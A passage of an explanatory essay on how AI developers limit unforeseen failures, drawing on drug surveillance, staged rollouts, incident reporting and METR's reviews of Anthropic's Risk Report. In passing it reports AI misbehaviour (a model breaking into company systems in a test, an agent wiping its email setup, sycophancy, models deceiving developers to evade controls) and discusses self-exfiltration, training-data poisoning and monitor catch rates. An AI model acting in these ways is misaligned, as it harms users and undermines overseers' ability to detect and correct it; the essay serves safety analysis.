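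Developers can enforce such rules outside the model instead. Among the systems that Kovalenko and Redchych review, Progent gives each action the fewest privileges it needs, and POLAR, from 2026, blocks actions that are hard to reverse. They also cite Li (2026), who found that when leading agents were unsure whether an earlier action had gone through, they repeated it in 56% to 74% of cases, which could mean paying a bill twice. Attaching a unique key to each request lets the receiving service discard duplicates, whatever made the agent repeat the action. In one comparison, this cut the rate of repeats from 28% to 4%.

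All this depends on correct labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools by Trofimov and Novikov (2026), which found that such labels were widely used but too coarse to describe what a tool does.

Even a careful label could mislead for the household robot, because whether an action is reversible depends on what happens before anyone reverses it. Moving a box would count as an ordinary write that needs no approval, but if a child falls because the box was moved, putting it back won't undo the fall.

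Approval also relies on the person who gives it being able to see the danger. The owner asked for the box, so they may well say yes without thinking. But if the robot mentioned that the box was touching a door, an owner who knew about the broken latch might remember it. The reminder would probably work less well if the robot had already asked dozens of questions that day.

### Releasing slowly

A developer can release a new model to a few users first, watch what happens, and restore the old model if something goes wrong. This can limit the harm from a failure nobody predicted, as long as someone notices it in time.

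Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and a new fault harms the user in one of every 10,000. A full release then causes 100 cases a day, and a release to 1% of users causes one. How much harm this prevents depends on what it takes for people to notice:

| When people notice | Cases by then, full release | Cases by then, release to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| After three days | 300 | 3 |
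| After 50 cases | 50, in half a day | 50, in 50 days |

If people need 50 cases to see a pattern, the small release does as much harm before they see it as a release to everyone would. It still does less harm while staff restore the old model, because fewer people are using the new one. But a developer who moved on to all users after a week would have seen only about seven cases. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group first, and those users seemed to like it.

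Rolling back can also go wrong. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and accidentally left an old program active on the eighth, which began sending unwanted orders. Staff who didn't yet understand the problem removed the new software from the other seven, which made things worse. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

### Side effects of approved drugs

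Medicines are the best-measured precedent for monitoring a product after release. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

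Downing and colleagues attribute this partly to the "inherent limitations" of evaluation before approval (quoted in Healio, 2017). Most trials used to decide approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no such patient. And a six-month trial can't reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients take part.

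Not all of these events were unforeseen failures. A boxed warning may concern a danger that the trials had already hinted at, and the FDA may take a long time to act on a problem that doctors know about.

In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on indirect signs of benefit. They found later safety actions for 36 of the drugs (69%), with the first after a median of 2.2 years. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 32%, because it also includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety communications affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%), though over a shorter period.

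For 13 drugs, the studies that the FDA required to confirm benefit also had to examine safety. Twelve of those drugs had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring helps to find harm, which is plausible, but the FDA may also have asked for more safety data on the drugs it was already worried about.

Monitoring can collect a lot of data without teaching us much. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies of drugs and vaccines already in use, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 3.1% of patients had a suspected reaction that the label didn't mention, but the overall conclusion was that there was no significant new information. Without similar patients who didn't take the drug, researchers can't easily tell which reactions it caused.

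AI developers should also expect tests to miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Their task is easier in some ways, because they can assign users at random to the old or the new model, which gives them a comparison group, and they can often replace a model within a day.

Other differences between drugs and AI systems make harm harder to limit. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, while a company may replace a model within months, so 4.2 years of experience would mostly concern models that nobody uses any more. People also keep finding new uses for a chatbot. Doctors know how to recognise liver failure, but an AI system may cause a kind of harm that nobody has a name for. Replacing a model also doesn't restore the files it deleted or recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

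### Adding incidents to the list

After an unforeseen failure, people can at least add it to the list of known failure modes. Kornek and colleagues measured how much a list can grow this way. Their radiotherapy department started with 23 failure modes for its standard treatment. Staff could report an incident anonymously by pressing the button for a listed failure mode, or a separate button if none matched. For each relevant new issue, an analyst worked out which failure modes could have contributed to it, and these were added as new buttons after a team had reviewed them.

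Staff sent 304 reports in 15 months. Six described adverse events, 32 near misses and 266 inconveniences. Of the 133 reports relevant to the list of failure modes, 91 matched an existing entry. The other 42 added 16 entries, bringing the total from 23 to 39.

The original list had therefore anticipated 68% of the relevant reports, slightly more than in the three earlier hospital comparisons. But one entry, an organ that was missing or wrongly marked on the planning scan, accounted for 68 of those reports. Of the other 65, the list had anticipated only 23, or about 35%.

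The missed failures here seem to have been about as serious as those already listed. On average, the new entries had about the same risk priority numbers as the old ones, though a comparison of 39 entries could easily miss a moderate difference. The highest score, 320, was for a new entry in which a clerk mistypes a patient's details, fails to find the existing record and creates a second one. Another new entry was that an experimental AI model might mark healthy tissue as a tumour.

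Staff reports can't replace the original list of expected failures, because 12 of the 23 failures on it never appeared in the reports. Kornek and colleagues refused to lower any estimate of how often a failure occurs, because staff don't report everything.

AI has no equivalent that covers the whole industry. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

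- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- developers lose control of a model and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This too is a list, and it would probably exclude ChatGPT's flattery and a test in which a model broke into a company's systems without injuring anyone. If the German hospital had recorded only its six adverse events, it would probably have added far fewer entries. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept a wider range of cases but rely heavily on news stories, so they mostly cover failures that journalists have heard about.

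Otherwise, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish and on luck. For example, Anthropic came across the test runs containing its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

### When a model isn't capable enough

If an agent lacks the ability to do something, no fault, foreseen or unforeseen, can make it do it. A robot that can lift only two kilograms won't drop a wardrobe on anyone, so nobody needs to list the faults that might lead to that accident. Much of the argument that current AI models won't cause a catastrophe is that they lack the ability to cause one.

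Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

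The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed parts of it. METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

Anthropic's argument depends on a list of eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers. The company claims that this "threat modeling is sufficient". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that Anthropic thought about those eight dangers specifically, so its success in dealing with them is little evidence that it could deal with a ninth. The evidence would be stronger if the company hadn't known about the eight in advance.

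Limited capability is a better answer than a longer list to the objection that experts will miss some failure modes. If a model can't carry out a long, secret plan without making mistakes, it will probably also fail at a kind of plan that nobody listed.

But this covers only harm that takes skill. Uncovering a cellar door takes none, and the agent that wiped its own email setup wasn't carrying out a clever plan. Someone also has to show that the capability is missing, which becomes harder as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Based partly on other evidence, METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

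METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By November, METR (2026) considered the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers.

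The argument that a model is too limited to cause serious harm can fail as soon as a more capable model is built. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The developer needs safeguards that work against a capable model before that happens, and METR's review gives little reason to think that Anthropic's already do.

### When the first failure is too late

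Rollback and incident reports work only if people survive the first failure, notice it and have time to react. Some harms don't allow this.

**Irreversible harm.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For reversible ones, as Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a model would have to try so much before it succeeded that monitoring would catch it at least once. If monitoring catches 30% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten is

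1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

But if the first attempt succeeds and nobody can undo it, the relevant figure is 30%. If the monitor doesn't recognise this kind of attack at all, ten attempts are no more likely to be caught than one. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, because the company had overlooked the intrusions in its own cybersecurity tests.

Harm can build up faster than people can diagnose its cause. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to respond, and some of what they did made the problem worse. An automatic limit on how much the software could lose would not have depended on staff finding the cause.

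Some harm is hard to notice. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. The clearest evidence came from a trial that compared patients on Vioxx with others on a placebo. If an AI system made people's decisions slightly worse, their mistakes would probably look as ordinary as those heart attacks did.

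If waiting for the first failure is not an option, someone has to decide before release whether a system is safe enough. People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued in 1998, puts it on whoever proposes an activity that may do serious harm. A developer knows the system best, profits from releasing it and can choose to wait, while much of the harm may fall on people who had no say.

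Drug regulation already works roughly like this. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that the FDA traditionally requires a company to show, generally in at least two well-controlled trials, that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Critics reply that a strict version of this rule would block everything, because nobody can prove the absence of a failure that nobody has thought of. Waiting also does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter American drug laws had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without a clear gain in quality. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because refusing a technology carries risks too. On this view, people who want to stop a release should at least describe a plausible way it could go wrong, so that the developer has something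 to test.

That last demand seems unfair for unforeseen failures, because critics would have to list the failures themselves, and anything they missed would count as safe. The critics are right that a developer can't prove the list is complete, but it can prove more limited things, such as that an agent can't access the company's payments, or that staff have practised restoring the old model and can do it within an hour. It seems reasonable to demand this kind of proof from developers, and more of it when the harm would be hard to undo. A company that publishes a model's weights can't roll back the release, so it would need much stronger evidence that the model can't do serious harm.
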